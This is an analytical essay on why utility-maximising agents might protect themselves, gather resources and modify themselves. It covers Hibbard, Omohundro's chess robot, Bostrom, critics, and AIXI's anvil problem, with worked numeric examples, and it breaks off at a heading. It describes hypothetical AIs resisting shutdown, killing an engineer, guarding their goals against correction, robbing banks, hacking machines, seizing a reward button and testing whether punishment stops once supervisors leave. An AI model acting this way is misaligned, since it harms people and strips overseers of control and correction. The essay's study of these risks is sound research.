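# Why agents that account for their own vulnerability and resource limits tend to acquire resources and change themselves

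## The argument in outline, with a small worked example

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. The theory often assumes that the agent maximises utility, which means it scores possible outcomes and acts to get the highest score it can. Since 2008 several researchers have argued that such an agent will tend to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own workings almost regardless of its purpose, because an agent that is broken or short of computing power achieves less. These actions are instrumental, in that the agent chooses them because they raise the utility it can reach later and need not value them for their own sake. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) makes this argument using the example of a chess-playing robot.

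In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, ties self-protection to agents that account for the damage the world can do to them, and resource gathering to agents that account for the limits of what they have. These conditions matter because much of the standard mathematics of agents, including Hibbard's own basic equations, leaves out both vulnerability and resource limits.

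### The terms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone planning a long walk, who gives 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 5 to a dry walk carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice. The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. If the utilities were 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

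A history is the record of everything the agent has done and observed up to a given time, like a driver's log of every turn and road sign. A policy is the rule for choosing the next action from the history, such as "turn back if the last two bridges were under water". An environment model predicts what the agent will observe after each possible action. Hibbard compares it to the street map in a self-driving car, which lets the car estimate how likely it is to see Bud's Diner on the right if it drives down a given street.

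The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts utility. A tenant with two months left on the lease has little reason to insulate the loft, while an owner may have plenty. Some horizons are a simple cut-off. Others come from a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for every step of delay. For a company that discounts yearly, a dollar of profit next year is worth γ dollars now, and a dollar the year after is worth γ² dollars.

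Hibbard combines these pieces in a pair of equations. Write h for a history, ha for that history followed by action a, and hao for the same with observation o added. Let u be the utility function, ρ the environment model and v the total value that the agent can expect from a given point onwards. Then:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the largest v(ha) over all actions a)

v(ha) = the sum over all observations o of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

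The policy is to take the action with the largest v(ha). Each equation uses the other's result, so the calculation branches like moves and replies in chess until it reaches the horizon. At every later step, the first equation again takes the largest value over all actions, which assumes that the agent still exists and can still run the same calculation. Hibbard acknowledges this in section 5.3 of the book. In the basic equations, the agent never dies or loses its faculties, it always has enough computing power to finish within one time step, and nothing in the environment can spy on it or damage it.

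Equations like these describe a Cartesian agent, which is separate from its world and interacts with it only through observations and actions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of Alexei, who plays a video game by watching the screen and using the controller, and never has to think about himself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the idea more precisely as the condition that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of its world, runs on the world's resources, and can change or break like anything else there. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same material as the rest of that world and is too small to hold a complete model of it in her head.

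A self-model is the part of an agent's predictions that represents its own hardware, program, limits or performance. A driver has one if she knows that her car can go 300 kilometres on a full tank and that she gets drowsy after dark. A street map would not include this information. Having a self-model differs from being embedded. Every computer is embedded, since someone can unplug it, but its program may or may not represent that fact.

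Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, formally distinguish a model that predicts observations from actions, a model that predicts the agent's actions from its observations, and a model that predicts both together. They show that these can differ greatly even for one agent in one world. In their example, a hidden switch sits in one of two positions. One action resets it at random, the other holds it still, and the agent gets only a noisy reading of its position. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many distinct states of knowledge, while predicting the actions of a simple controller with three memory states takes only a handful. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents with the joint kind of model, which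 forecast their own next action along with their next observation. Such a model is still only part of a self-model, because an agent could forecast its actions well and have no estimate of when its power supply will fail.

### The premises

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Damage lowers the utility that the agent can reach later, and added resources raise it.
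3. The agent's predictions represent both of these facts.
4. So the agent pays for protection, and for resources, whenever the gain it predicts exceeds the cost.

Hibbard opens chapter 8 with his version of the argument, stated in two conditional sentences. Agents that "include their vulnerability to the environment in their calculations" will choose actions to protect themselves. Agents that include their resource limits will choose actions to increase their resources, and will therefore evolve. He had stated both tendencies three chapters earlier without these conditions.

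Both sentences use "if" rather than "only if", so they don't rule out self-protection in an agent that fails the condition. A robot vacuum cleaner can return to its dock when the battery runs low because an engineer wrote that rule, without any prediction of its own failure. "Only if" is defensible for actions that the agent selects by calculating expected utility, because when the agent predicts no failure, protection would use resources for no expected gain.

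Hibbard also objects to the usual vocabulary. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had used "drives" for tendencies that will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke of instrumental goals. Hibbard answers that an agent of this kind has no drives or goals beyond what its utility function expresses. Self-protection is an action that the agent takes only when it raises expected utility. He thinks it especially important not to picture a second set of motives that conflict with the utility function, because that picture hides a remedy: if people prefer histories in which AI agents do not spy, lie or manipulate, some utility function expresses that preference. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also had doubts about "drive", because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. He points out that we would not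 normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is useful for most of their other aims.

Hibbard regards the assumption of utility maximisation as hardly restrictive. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that an agent with gaps or circles in its preferences cannot decide between some outcomes, so the assumption covers every agent that can. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he seems to be right. Preferences without gaps or circles are enough to assign numbers to outcomes that are certain. But spending resources on protection is a choice between gambles, and for gambles the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern needs two further conditions, as Hibbard's own book explains.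 One of them, independence, requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses the preference between them. An agent could violate independence and still always be able to decide.

Damage makes a great many goals harder to achieve, and resources make them easier. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase, which Tarsney repeats, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. But there are exceptions. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine it runs on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more generally that an agent may have several goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can count against staying switched on. So we can't predict what the agent will do from the fact that survival serves one goal unless we also know its other goals and their weights.

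The premise about representation gets the least attention. Thorstad sets out the standard argument as a step from "survival would raise the agent's chances" to "the agent is likely to pursue survival". He criticises the step for what it assumes about goals, but it also assumes that the agent can tell what survival would do for it. Bostrom partly acknowledges this when he says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this an explicit requirement, which it calls "strategic awareness". A planning system has strategic awareness if it can use its models to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses those same models to make its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not qualify because its models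 cover only the game.

Being capable does not guarantee that an agent models its own vulnerability. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to handle a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose their actions partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and shows that somewhat less general agents also have such a model. Both results concern a model of the environment, so if nothing in the environment where an agent learned could harm it, even a perfectly accurate model would not include harm to the agent.

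### A machine, a shield and a second processor

An imaginary machine makes one unit of output per step for up to ten steps, and its utility is its total output. After each step, it has a 0.1 probability of failing permanently. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure a "terminal state" in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, meaning a state that the agent cannot leave and from which no outside reset can restore it. The probability that the machine is still running is 0.9 at the second step, 0.81 at the third, and so on, so its expected output is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.51 units.

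The machine can give up its first step's output to fit a shield that immediately cuts the risk of failure to 0.01 per step. Its expected output is then 0 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 8.56 units. An agent whose model includes failure fits the shield.

If the agent's model leaves out failure but failure can still happen in the world, the agent predicts 10 units without the shield and 9 with it, so it declines the shield. Its real expected output stays at 6.51, about two units less than it would be with the shield, and its calculation misses this loss. The agent also declines the shield if it represents failure but puts the unshielded risk below roughly 3.5 per cent a step, so the accuracy of its estimate matters too.

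The utility function can also reverse the choice. Suppose the operators have forbidden shields, and the agent's utility function deducts three units for fitting one. The agent now gets 5.56 with the shield and 6.51 without it, so even an agent that models its own vulnerability perfectly leaves the shield off. This is a small example of both Thorstad's objection and the remedy Hibbard has in mind.

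The example for resources assumes that the machine cannot fail. A second processor takes two steps to install, during which the machine makes nothing, and then doubles its rate of output. The machine makes 16 units in the remaining eight steps, compared with 10 if it carries on as before. Installing the processor is a self-modification, meaning a change that an agent makes to its own program, policy, utility function or hardware. An agent that treats its rate of output as fixed predicts 8 units with the processor and 10 without it, so it refuses. This error is separate from ignoring wear. An agent that represents wear but treats its speed as fixed will add the shield and refuse the processor.

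Both purchases reduce output at first and increase it later, so whether they are worth making can depend on the horizon, even for an agent that represents everything correctly. The shield columns below include failure, unlike the processor columns.

| Steps counted | No shield | Shield | No processor | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.44 | 2.94 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 4.85 | 6 | 8 |
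| 10 | 6.51 | 8.56 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 17.21 | 20 | 36 |

The shield is worth buying only over a horizon of six steps or more. The processor breaks even at four steps and is worth buying beyond that. A discount factor has much the same effect. With no cut-off, the processor is worth buying when γ is above about 0.71 and the shield when γ is above about 0.78. Similarly, Christov-Moore and colleagues observe that agents that try to keep as many future states as possible within their control will generally act differently with a short horizon than with a long one.

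Someone who saw the machine leave the shield on the shelf could not tell from that alone whether its model omitted failure, its horizon was short or its utility function penalised shields. To find out, we have to look at how the agent makes its predictions. So for any agent, from Omohundro's chess-playing robot to Hibbard's agent that learns a model of its own performance, we need to ask what it represents about itself and what it does as a result.

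## Omohundro's chess-playing robot

In 2007 Stephen Omohundro ran Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build software that could understand and improve itself, and he had begun to ask publicly how such software would behave. His 2008 paper on the subject opens with a line quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026): "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" Presenting the paper in Memphis that March, he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting anyone who tried to unplug it, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

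The robot's only goal is to play good chess, and nobody programs it to acquire resources or change itself. It takes the actions it predicts will best achieve its goal. Omohundro counts any system that pursues a goal this way as intelligent, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He derives the rest of the robot's behavior in steps, and their order matters here because the robot's knowledge of itself enters partway through.

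### From better chess to a utility function

The argument starts with self-improvement. A sufficiently powerful robot can change its own software or hardware. A good move helps to win one game, but a faster search algorithm helps in every game from then on. The robot has to make the improvement only once and benefits for as long as it runs, so it gains most by improving early, as Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He doubts that designers could prevent this. If they lock the robot out of its own code, or give it a kind of revulsion at editing that code, it can build a second program to do the improved calculation or run new code in a layer on top of the old.

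If the robot edits itself carelessly, it might slightly change its own goal and then play little chess, or none, for the rest of its existence. That would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings before editing them, and Omohundro concludes that almost every such system will have a strong drive to model itself carefully.

The same worry leads the robot to state its goal explicitly. Its designers may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm, for example in the way the program scores positions. Later versions of the robot will edit themselves too, and they can serve the present goal reliably only if they can tell what it is. If the robot also plays checkers, it needs some way, such as a utility function, to decide how much chess to give up for how much checkers.

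Omohundro then argues that the robot will come to maximise expected utility. He relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and its later extensions, which imply that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Similarly, a bookmaker can exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs by offering bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

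Animals also have weaknesses of this kind, because evolution removes only those that do harm in situations that actually occur. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. A program that can inspect itself would also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would remove them if the repair took few enough resources. Hibbard assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, whereas Omohundro tries to show that self-improvement turns other kinds of agent into maximisers.

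### Protecting the goal, the robot and its supplies

Once the robot has a utility function, it has reason to protect that function from change. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It would then work to destroy the books it had valued. The chess robot would resist even a mild change, such as a new interest in checkers, because the change would lead it to play less chess. It might keep copies of its utility function in safe places.

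The robot also has to protect the way it measures success. Suppose a register in its memory counts the games it has won. If its utility function increases with that number, the robot can change the number directly and stop playing. If the function depends on games won in the world, a false count gains the robot nothing.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which depend on the fact that the utility function is itself a physical thing stored somewhere.

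- The function may refer to itself. His example is an agent whose utility is the total time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero. The best thing this agent can do is change the function.
- Storing the function may be expensive. An agent that is short of memory might delete the parts it never expects to use.
- A changed function may influence other agents. By adding a preference for revenge, even costly revenge, and letting a possible attacker see it, an agent can make its threat believable. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

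He regards the self-referring function as obscure and the storage problem as unlikely, but finds the revenge case more interesting, and it may also be the least unusual of the three. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend it from revenge to promises, bargaining and blackmail, and suggest that agents in fierce competition might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing others. In 2013 Omohundro added cases in which an agent gives up part of its goal to save the rest. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might agree to a partial change to avoid destruction. So an agent that deals with others may have reason to bargain over its goals as well as defend them. Later work on agents that can rewrite themselves treats this formally.

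The robot also has reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess without power. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has reason to kill the engineer, since nothing in a simple chess utility function penalizes murder. Omohundro predicts less drastic precautions too, such as stronger hardware, duplicate data and copies of the robot in several places. Copies make the loss of any one machine less serious, but each robot would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

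In the 2007 summit talk, Omohundro says that an agent typically gives its own death the lowest possible utility. That is true of his example, a robot whose utility function counts the games it wins, because nothing is worse than winning no more games. It would not be true if the function also subtracted a point for each loss, because a robot that expected to lose more games than it won would then score higher switched off and would have no reason to resist being unplugged.

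Omohundro's argument ends with resources. All computation and physical work uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so having more of them would help with almost any goal. The robot has reason to rob a bank, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors, and to break into other people's computers, because it could use them. If it plans far enough ahead, it also has reason to leave the planet. At the summit, Omohundro said "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". Hibbard later adapted the example, describing a robot that might dismantle the world for material to enlarge its chess brain.

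The robot would also use what it already has more efficiently. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", it should divide each resource so that a little more would add the same expected utility in any use. Suppose an extra gigabyte of memory would win two more games in a thousand if used for stored openings, and five more if used for saved calculations. The robot should then move memory from openings to calculations until the two gains are equal. To do so, it needs estimates of what its own parts contribute.

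### What the robot must already know

In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro describes the self-model as something designers build in. He defines self-improving systems as those with formal models of their own program, their programming language, the logic they reason in and the hardware they run on. By March 2008, he was instead arguing that the robot will be driven to model itself because editing itself is dangerous.

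The later version applies to more systems, but it assumes too little about them. Omohundro requires only that the system have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". The robot could predict the effects of moving a bishop or a chair without representing its own program at all. For caution about self-modification to make sense, it must predict that one of its actions can change the program that will choose its later moves. It must also predict that the changed program might play better, and that it might pursue something other than chess.

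An invented example shows what each of these predictions contributes. A robot has time for 100 games and wins half of them. Rewriting its own program would take no time and would raise its winning rate to 80 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the rewrite would corrupt its goal, after which it would win no games. Studying the program first would take as long as five games, but would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The table gives the number of wins the robot would predict.

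| What the robot represents | No rewrite | Rewrite at once | Study, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its playing strength as fixed | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |
| That a rewrite can improve its play | 50 | 80 | 76 |
| That a rewrite can also corrupt its goal | 50 | 72 | 75.2 |

Only the robot in the bottom row has reason to study itself. The robot in the top row changes nothing, and the one in the middle row rewrites itself at once, although its true expectation is then only 72 wins. So Omohundro's step can improve an agent's rough self-model, but it cannot give the agent that rough model in the first place.

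In the Stanford talk, Omohundro gives a good reason why an agent that studies itself before acting need not also study its studying, and so on without end. Thinking uses resources, so at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. He also suggests that a system could learn facts about itself from experience, such as how well its memory performs on average. This might give the system a rough self-model if its experience includes its own performance. A program that learns only from records of chess games gets no evidence about what happens when someone edits it.

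Some critics complain that Omohundro offers no mechanism by which his drives would arise in a machine that lacks whatever produced them in animals. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the complaint and replies that recursive self-improvement can create a goal of self-preservation without anyone programming it. The reply is sound for an agent that already represents a threat to itself, although ordinary expected-utility calculation is enough in that case, without recursive self-improvement. But the critics have a point, because the reply doesn't explain how the agent came to represent the threat.

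### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012 as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. His claim is weaker than Omohundro's, which covers almost every sufficiently powerful system, and he spends much of the paper on cases where these things are not worth having.

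Self-preservation is useful to an agent if its goal concerns the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist. A robot that cared only about winning this afternoon's game would have no such reason to keep existing after the game ended. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival, because a successor with the same final goals can carry on the work. He also names situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. These include Omohundro's storage and commitment cases, as well as two that Bostrom adds: agents that want to have different goals and agents that respond to what others want their goals to be.

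Becoming more intelligent also takes resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom also cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Technology, too, may take more resources to develop than it is worth, especially to an agent that discounts the future heavily.

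Resources are the most important case because they produce the most alarming predictions. Bostrom says that pursuing more resources is often not worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire them, or no way to turn raw materials into something useful. If the agent arrives late, its competitors may already have taken everything within reach. By this reasoning, a chess robot with today's rockets probably should not build a spaceship.

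But Bostrom thinks these limits mostly disappear for a superintelligent agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals. One self-copying probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe, so even a small benefit could justify launching it. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as checking used up nothing it valued. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because even a small penalty for using resources would eventually outweigh the shrinking benefit of another check.

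### Is the plug part of the game?

Jan Broersen attacks the example more directly in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post for the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems. He first argues that only the programmers have goals, and that a chess program just follows an algorithm through a search space, the set of possibilities its designers defined. He is willing to speak of the program's goals as a convenient way to describe what it does, but his main objection is that such a goal has meaning only inside the search space. In chess, that space contains positions and legal moves but no plug, engineer or bank, so the program's search for the best way to win cannot include them. With more computing power, the program would only search further through the same game.

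This correctly describes an ordinary chess engine. It also shows that Omohundro's phrase "sufficiently powerful" is ambiguous, since it could refer to how well a system searches or to how much of the world it searches over. Making a chess engine stronger only improves how well it searches.

Broersen then considers an algorithm whose search space extends beyond chess. He agrees that we can expect such an algorithm to find the tactics Omohundro describes, but says that relying on this assumes what Omohundro set out to prove. He argues that if we teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, we should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. He also finds it hard to imagine what a completely general search space would look like or how anyone could manage it, since it would have to be infinite in many dimensions, including concepts, time and experiences.

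This concedes most of what Omohundro needs. He assumes that his robot can act in the world and has a wide range of options, and he concludes that it would choose some that nobody intended it to use. The designers may give it a camera and an arm so that it can find and move the pieces, without noticing that the same arm can hold a plug in its socket. Broersen's drone makes the result look obvious because its designers built it to kill. A system can cause trouble even with a finite search space, if that space includes actions that keep it plugged in.

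Broersen's objection concerns which actions and events the robot can consider, but the robot must also represent what those events would do to it. It might represent the plug as an object on the floor and predict correctly that pulling it will make a lamp go dark, yet fail to represent that its own program runs on the same circuit. Its search space would then include unplugging the robot, but not the fact that it would play no more chess afterwards.

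### Could happen, or very likely would

A different objection accepts that the robot might behave as Omohundro describes and asks how likely this is. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, conclude that his predictions work much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must. Their more detailed discussion, posted online as *AI prediction case study 5*, separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives. They consider it nearly certain, because Omohundro describes a route on which every step helps the AI achieve its original goal. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely would end up with them, and this needs at least four further assumptions:

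1. Generic superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant part of humanity, or else ordinary humans would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent.
2. The benefits of becoming harder to exploit outweigh the dangers of becoming an expected-utility maximiser.
3. Realistic agents with utility functions are similar enough for general claims about nearly all of them to be meaningful.
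4. Such agents would have the drives so strongly that they would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

Using people as a test case assumes that AIs can have any motivation that humans have. Humans should then show the same drives, yet many people turn down powerful careers and some distrust learning. The case study quotes the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that the learned and witty were fitter to act for Satan. One reader commented on the post that giving up some thinking ability for pleasure is no counterexample, since an agent ought to trade a means for something it values in itself. Others might say that people have short lives and that learning takes them a lot of time and effort. These replies explain the human behaviour fairly well, but they also make the strong claim harder to apply, because the effort required and its other values could lead an AI to make similar trades.

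The assumption about exploitation is a more serious problem for the argument. A possible loss matters only if someone is likely to cause it. People buy pointless extended warranties, but most of them do not lose money to the same trick repeatedly. Bostrom had made a similar point about agents that do not expect to meet clever bookmakers or that refuse to bet. Agents might even agree not to become fully rational, to keep a group together. Full expected-utility calculation also takes more resources than any real agent has, as Omohundro accepts, so the agent could get only part of the benefit.

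The case study adds that a utility function can leave out something the agent used to care about, and a maximiser will then sacrifice it for the smallest gain elsewhere. An agent could therefore decide that becoming a maximiser was too dangerous, especially if it understood itself poorly. Omohundro argues that because careless self-change is risky, the robot will study itself and write down its goals. But if that study leaves enough doubt, the same risk is a reason to leave the goals implicit in the algorithm.

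Armstrong and his colleagues still consider the strong version useful as a simplified model. Economists use supply and demand curves without believing that they describe every buyer, and designers could likewise use Omohundro's robot as a standard case and explain how their own system differs from it. An ordinary chess engine, for example, differs from the robot because it represents only the board.

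Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you're turned off, you should try to prevent anyone from turning you off. He gives similar sentences for gathering resources, keeping the goal, making copies and improving algorithms. Audience members had objected that economics doesn't describe intelligence, that the argument treats machines as people, or that it applies only to things that evolved. He answers that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. He allows for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. He also welcomes the formal model in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which proves results about resources and describes the earlier arguments as compelling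 but mainly philosophical.

The short version of Omohundro's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that self-protection requires emotions or a survival instinct, but it gives much less support to the strong claim. "You should" is advice, and an agent can follow it only if it knows that being switched off would stop it playing chess. Bacteria don't support the strong claim either, because natural selection gave them their defences, much as an engineer gave the robot vacuum cleaner its docking rule. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the argument more cautiously: a smart system with a specific goal may have a reason to stay active, but this does not mean that every AI system will protect itself. *The Veto Variable* goes further and says that an agent that derives its subgoals from its final goal will, through its own reasoning, recognise and handle any threat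 to that goal. That would be true of a robot that knew what its plug was for, but a chess engine can derive every move from the aim of winning and still have no way to represent the person reaching for the switch.

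## AIXI, an agent that does not appear in its own model of the world

An agent's model of the world can be much broader than a chess engine's and still leave out the agent. AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every world that a computer program could simulate, but none of those worlds contains AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its utility is the total reward it collects up to its horizon. AIXI does not know at the start what kind of environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones at once and gives the simpler ones more weight. The measure of complexity is K(ν), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment ν, and every extra bit halves the weight. If V(π, ν)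 is the total reward that policy π can expect in ν, then:

AIXI = the policy π with the largest sum, over all computable environments ν, of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

As percepts arrive, AIXI gives less weight to environments that predicted them badly. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13, so the shorter one starts with eight times the weight. If the shorter one gives each percept a probability of one half and the longer one correctly predicts every percept with certainty, their weights are equal after three steps, and the longer one has more weight from then on.

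*Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives AIXI's next action as a single long expression that alternates between picking the best action and averaging over the possible percepts until the agent's lifetime ends. This is the same branching calculation as in Hibbard's pair of equations, with the weighted collection of environments as the environment model.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this way of predicting makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. The sum in the formula is also used as a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, and AIXI gets the highest score by definition. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) regard that measure as only a first step, partly because the model behind it does not represent the agent's computation as a physical process that uses resources and has physical limits.

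### Why AIXI is not on its own list

The programs on AIXI's list take its actions as input and compute how the world responds. They don't compute the actions, so whatever picks them is outside the model.

No program can simulate the whole world, including the computer that runs AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI. To predict the next percept exactly, AIXI would have to determine what every program on the list will print next. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can tell these from programs that are just slow. Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A program can at best approach AIXI's choices by revising its own forever, with no way to confirm that it has reached them. Meulemans and colleagues add that, with an infinite horizon, even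 this works only for a version of AIXI whose actions may be slightly worse than the best ones.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that agents that learn the way AIXI does typically work well only if the true environment is among those they consider. AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI or the inner workings of its own computer.

Like Hibbard's equations, the formula also assumes that AIXI finishes its calculation at every step. The machine in the worked example gained by installing a second processor because this doubled its output. AIXI could value a stronger robot arm for the same reason, or a processor it could sell. But it has no reason to acquire a processor for its own calculations, because they already give the best action and no environment on its list makes their quality depend on hardware.

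Limiting AIXI to finite computing power does not fix this. Rob B's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl itself needs roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 1,000, that is more than 10^300 times the limit, so AIXItl takes far too many steps to be one of the programs it considers. The limits t and l are also fixed constants in its definition, and its predictions don't include what it would gain if someone raised them, so it has no reason to seek more computing power either.

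### The anvil

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that, as a result, both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" as an experiment. *Anvil Problem* quotes this remark and traces the problem to an assumption, shared by AIXI's formula and Hibbard's equations, that the agent will still be there to take the best action at every later step.

AIXI can learn to predict that an anvil will fall, that it will flatten the grey box in the corner of the laboratory, and that the picture from the camera will go dark. But it has no hypothesis in which its own calculations take place in the box and end when the box is destroyed. Rob B suggests that if dirt on the lens has spoiled its view before, AIXI might instead expect to see more clearly after smashing the camera.

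Muehlhauser and Helm generalise this to reinforcement learners, meaning agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward. They write that such an agent might never reach superintelligence because it "does not model itself" and so cannot protect or upgrade the machine it runs on. They hedge the conclusion about superintelligence but not the claim about hardware, which they make in a footnote without further argument.

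That step holds only in a narrower form. AIXI cannot protect or improve its hardware on the grounds that its later choices depend on it, but it can protect its hardware for other reasons, for example because people reward it for keeping the grey box dry. It would also protect other things that affect its rewards. Rob B expects that, with enough data, AIXI would work out that its best policy is to seize the button that delivers its rewards and neutralise anyone who might stop it. AIXI could therefore be dangerous to people while being careless of its own computer.

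### Can AIXI learn caution from small injuries?

Xia proposes to solve the anvil problem by training AIXI. A human supervisor lowers AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, and raises it when AIXI moves away from the edge of a volcano. Engineers can also stage harmless damage, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the right arm slows down. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after eight dangers that each hurt more as it got closer, it should predict the ninth quite well and can then avoid it without knowing what death is.

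This would probably work for many everyday dangers. For an anvil, it depends on whether AIXI also learns that some losses are permanent. Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and its usual routine gives a reward of 0.5 a step, for a total of 50. It suspects that some untried action would raise its reward to 1 a step, for a total of 100. If the action fails, AIXI expects to lose one step's reward and then return to its routine, for a total of 49.5. It should then try the action if the chance of success is above about 1 per cent. If failure would end all future reward, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. If engineers have repaired all the damage an agent has suffered, it has good evidence that failures can be temporary and none that they can be permanent, so harmless injuries could even make it bolder.

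Rob B raises related difficulties. AIXI would learn only what its supervisors think is deadly, and they may overlook an unusual danger. If AIXI suspected there was a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, deterring it might require an expected punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. AIXI would also notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button, so once the supervisors had gone home, it would have reason to test whether it would still be punished for approaching the cliff.

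Xia fairly objects that new experiences are hard for any reasoner, since people can't learn from their own deaths either. Rob B replies that people see others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves. AIXI could watch an anvil crush an identical machine, but it would receive this as a percept much like any other.

*Anvil Problem* mentions another possible repair: redefining how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen. AIXI normally treats its past actions as given. A revised version could recompute what it would have chosen at each earlier step, find that the arm did something else while the magnet was on the fuse, and conclude that an anvil would interfere much more. This seems more promising than punishment, because AIXI learns from the damage itself and the lesson still applies when nobody is watching. However,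 engineers would still have to stage the harmless interference before AIXI gets near an anvil.

### Death as missing probability

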